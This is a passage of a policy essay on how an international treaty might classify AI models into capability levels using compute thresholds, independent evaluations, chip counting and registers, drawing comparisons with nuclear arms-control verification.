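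One remedy is to count every new model at the top level until a test supports a lower one. Developers would then ask for tests, but they would want low scores, so the evaluators would have to be independent. The evaluators would also need access to the weights and a large enough budget to bring out the model's full ability.

The high default would also count many harmless models as dangerous while they waited to be tested. If developers registered 60 models a year and evaluators could test only 20, the queue would grow by 40 a year. Hiring more evaluators would be difficult. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

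Another remedy is to make tests compulsory. Inspectors can't demand a test of a model they have never heard of, so the requirement needs a trigger that doesn't depend on testing. Compute is the obvious candidate. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size before starting it, and must allow monitoring. Such a run takes chips, power and coordination, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Daley calls compute "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", because longer reasoning can add abilities without a new training run. A type rule would therefore use compute to decide which models must be tested, and set each model's level from the test results.

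START I set a minimum warhead count for new missiles. An AI treaty could similarly combine training compute with capability evaluations by using compute to set a model's minimum level. For example, every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could count as Level 2 or higher, even if its developer had tested it only in the chat window.

Each version leaves the developer a different way to keep the level down:

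| Treatment of a new model | Easiest way to a low level |
|---|---|
| No level until someone tests it | Avoid testing |
| Top level until someone tests it | Arrange a weak test |
| Compulsory test above a compute line | Train below the line, or arrange a weak test |
| Minimum level above a compute line | Train below the line |

The last two rules don't cover a capable model trained with little compute. The high default would cover it, but only if somebody registered it.

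Scholefield and colleagues warn that the science of evaluation is immature. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says its tests can't certify that a system is safe. A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so the type rule is much more reliable when tests raise a model's level than when they lower it or move the model out of a high default level.

A high score can mislead too. Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, points out that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests starting from a result that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon, and working back to a practical test. Convincing tests matter even more for a treaty than for a domestic law, because a government would have to restrict its own companies based on the result.

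Governments may also have to trust each other's test results. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would need to recognise one another's results. Under SALT II, by contrast, each side monitored the other's missile flights itself. Under MIRI's draft, international officials would run the tests, and governments could receive a summary. This is safer than relying on a rival's own report, but both sides would still have to trust those officials.

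### Fast changes, cheap copies and mixed descent

A country that wants more warheads on its missiles needs the warheads, trained crews and time, whereas a company can give a model new tools in minutes. The type rule still works despite this speed because a model's count stays the same when its tools are removed or restored.

A newly published scaffold is harder to handle. Land raised GPT-5.2's score on grid puzzles by 20 points without help from OpenAI. If a similar discovery moved a type from Level 2 to Level 3, every government that ran copies of it could suddenly exceed its Level 3 ceiling without having done anything. The treaty would need a grace period in which governments could shut down some copies.

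The treaty's text would also age quickly. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the 1997 procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI abilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a compute threshold immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A type rule would need a similar power to change the list of tests and the budget.

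Copying is a bigger difference between AI models and missiles. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. A model's weights can be sent out of a building over a cable, so a limit on the number of copies would mean little. A treaty would have to limit something scarcer, such as the chips that run the models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that advanced AI chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. A treaty might allow each side to run Level 3 types on at most 100,000 declared chips.

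Small clusters would still be a gap. MIRI's draft allows up to 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside declared facilities. This is reasonable for a limit on training, because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they also have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An undeclared cluster could therefore run a very large model for a modest number of users. A counting rule would have to tolerate such copies or require inspections of much smaller premises.

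Defining a type also requires knowing where a model came from. A merged model has two or more parents, and the rule could give it the highest level among them. A distilled model is harder to classify, because it learns from another model's outputs and inherits none of its weights. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. If the treaty traced descent through outputs, a DeepSeek model could belong to an American type, and an American company's test could raise China's count.

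Tracing descent only through weights avoids this. Placing new types at the top level until evaluators have finished testing them also removes most of the incentive to hide a model's parents. The remaining problem is that distillation can produce a capable model with too little compute to trigger a compulsory test.

### Whether AI is the kind of thing a treaty can count

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, think all of this starts from a "category error". In their view, arms control works by counting weapons and capping the total, while AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the compute, factories, talent and energy behind it. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". A note at the end of their article discloses that Claude 4.7 largely wrote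 the section that makes this argument, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with Claude, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

The legal brief example is a good objection to a treaty that classifies models by use, but it has less force against a type rule, which gives a model the same level however it is used. A more serious difficulty is that AI is general-purpose. Unlike a government that gives up a missile, one that shuts down a Level 3 model may also lose a tool that its hospitals and software companies rely on. Finke likewise expects governments to disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

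Inspectors would also have a harder judgment to make. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the example of sarin, a nerve agent whose discovery settles the matter because it has no civilian use. Inspectors who found a capable model would still have to judge whether its abilities are dangerous. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that a state can't be sure what a rival's model could do in another setting or after fine-tuning on special data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with existing treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards.

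These are better arguments against a numerical ceiling than against classification. A treaty could use the type rule to decide which models need protected weights, vetted users and advance notice to the other side, without limiting how many copies anyone runs. Hospitals could keep their model, and if a model were assigned too high a level, its owner would have to do some extra security work and paperwork.

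Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to break any agreement while American courts hold American companies to it. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access instead. But export controls depend on tracking chips too, and Dodge and Hochberg describe how poorly this works now. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Poor tracking would undermine a treaty's compute records as well as export controls.

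*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of START and New START, although weaker predecessors missed some major violations. But those systems monitored missiles, nuclear material and explosions, so their record doesn't settle whether a treaty could count AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a shift among researchers towards controls on hardware, partly because the older verification methods may not work for AI.

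### What governments might accept

Governments may not agree to use verification methods, even good ones. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms-control agreements in *Trust but Quantify*, rating the strength of their verification from 0 to 100 based on six features, such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. START I scored highest, at 58.69, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, about half as much as the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights.

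Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand strict inspections from the other, which is rarely true of all the members of a large multilateral treaty. Politics was not one of the six features, so this is an interpretation that the scores don't test. The team also chose the features' weights, and the work came out of a two-day research event. The explanation is still plausible, because the danger of biological weapons can't explain their weak verification.

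If Wan and colleagues are right, the United States and China could agree on stricter checks between themselves than a global treaty would contain, provided both wanted them equally. Daley explains that they might not, because the country in the lead has little reason to accept monitoring if its lead could become permanent. If leads in AI never last long, each country benefits from early warning of the other's large training runs. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the two governments may disagree about how much such a lead matters.

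Inspection also exposes secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that required inspectors to verify. Daley expects a vicious circle with AI, in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access.

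This problem affects the type rule more than a compute limit. Evaluators would need permission to run and fine-tune the other side's best models, and the questions they chose could reveal which attacks their own government feared. Running the tests on secure hardware could protect both sides' secrets, but both governments would first have to trust the hardware.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025, and they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. Wan and colleagues also think that capability-based rules are most feasible with lighter verification, such as reporting duties. A type rule could begin as a register without any ceiling. Each government would declare its most capable types, the hashes of their weights and the highest level each had reached in tests. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly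 agreed on launcher figures for SALT II. Governments could not fully check each other's entries in the AI register at first, but if a whistleblower or an incident later revealed a higher level, they could compare it with the signed figure.
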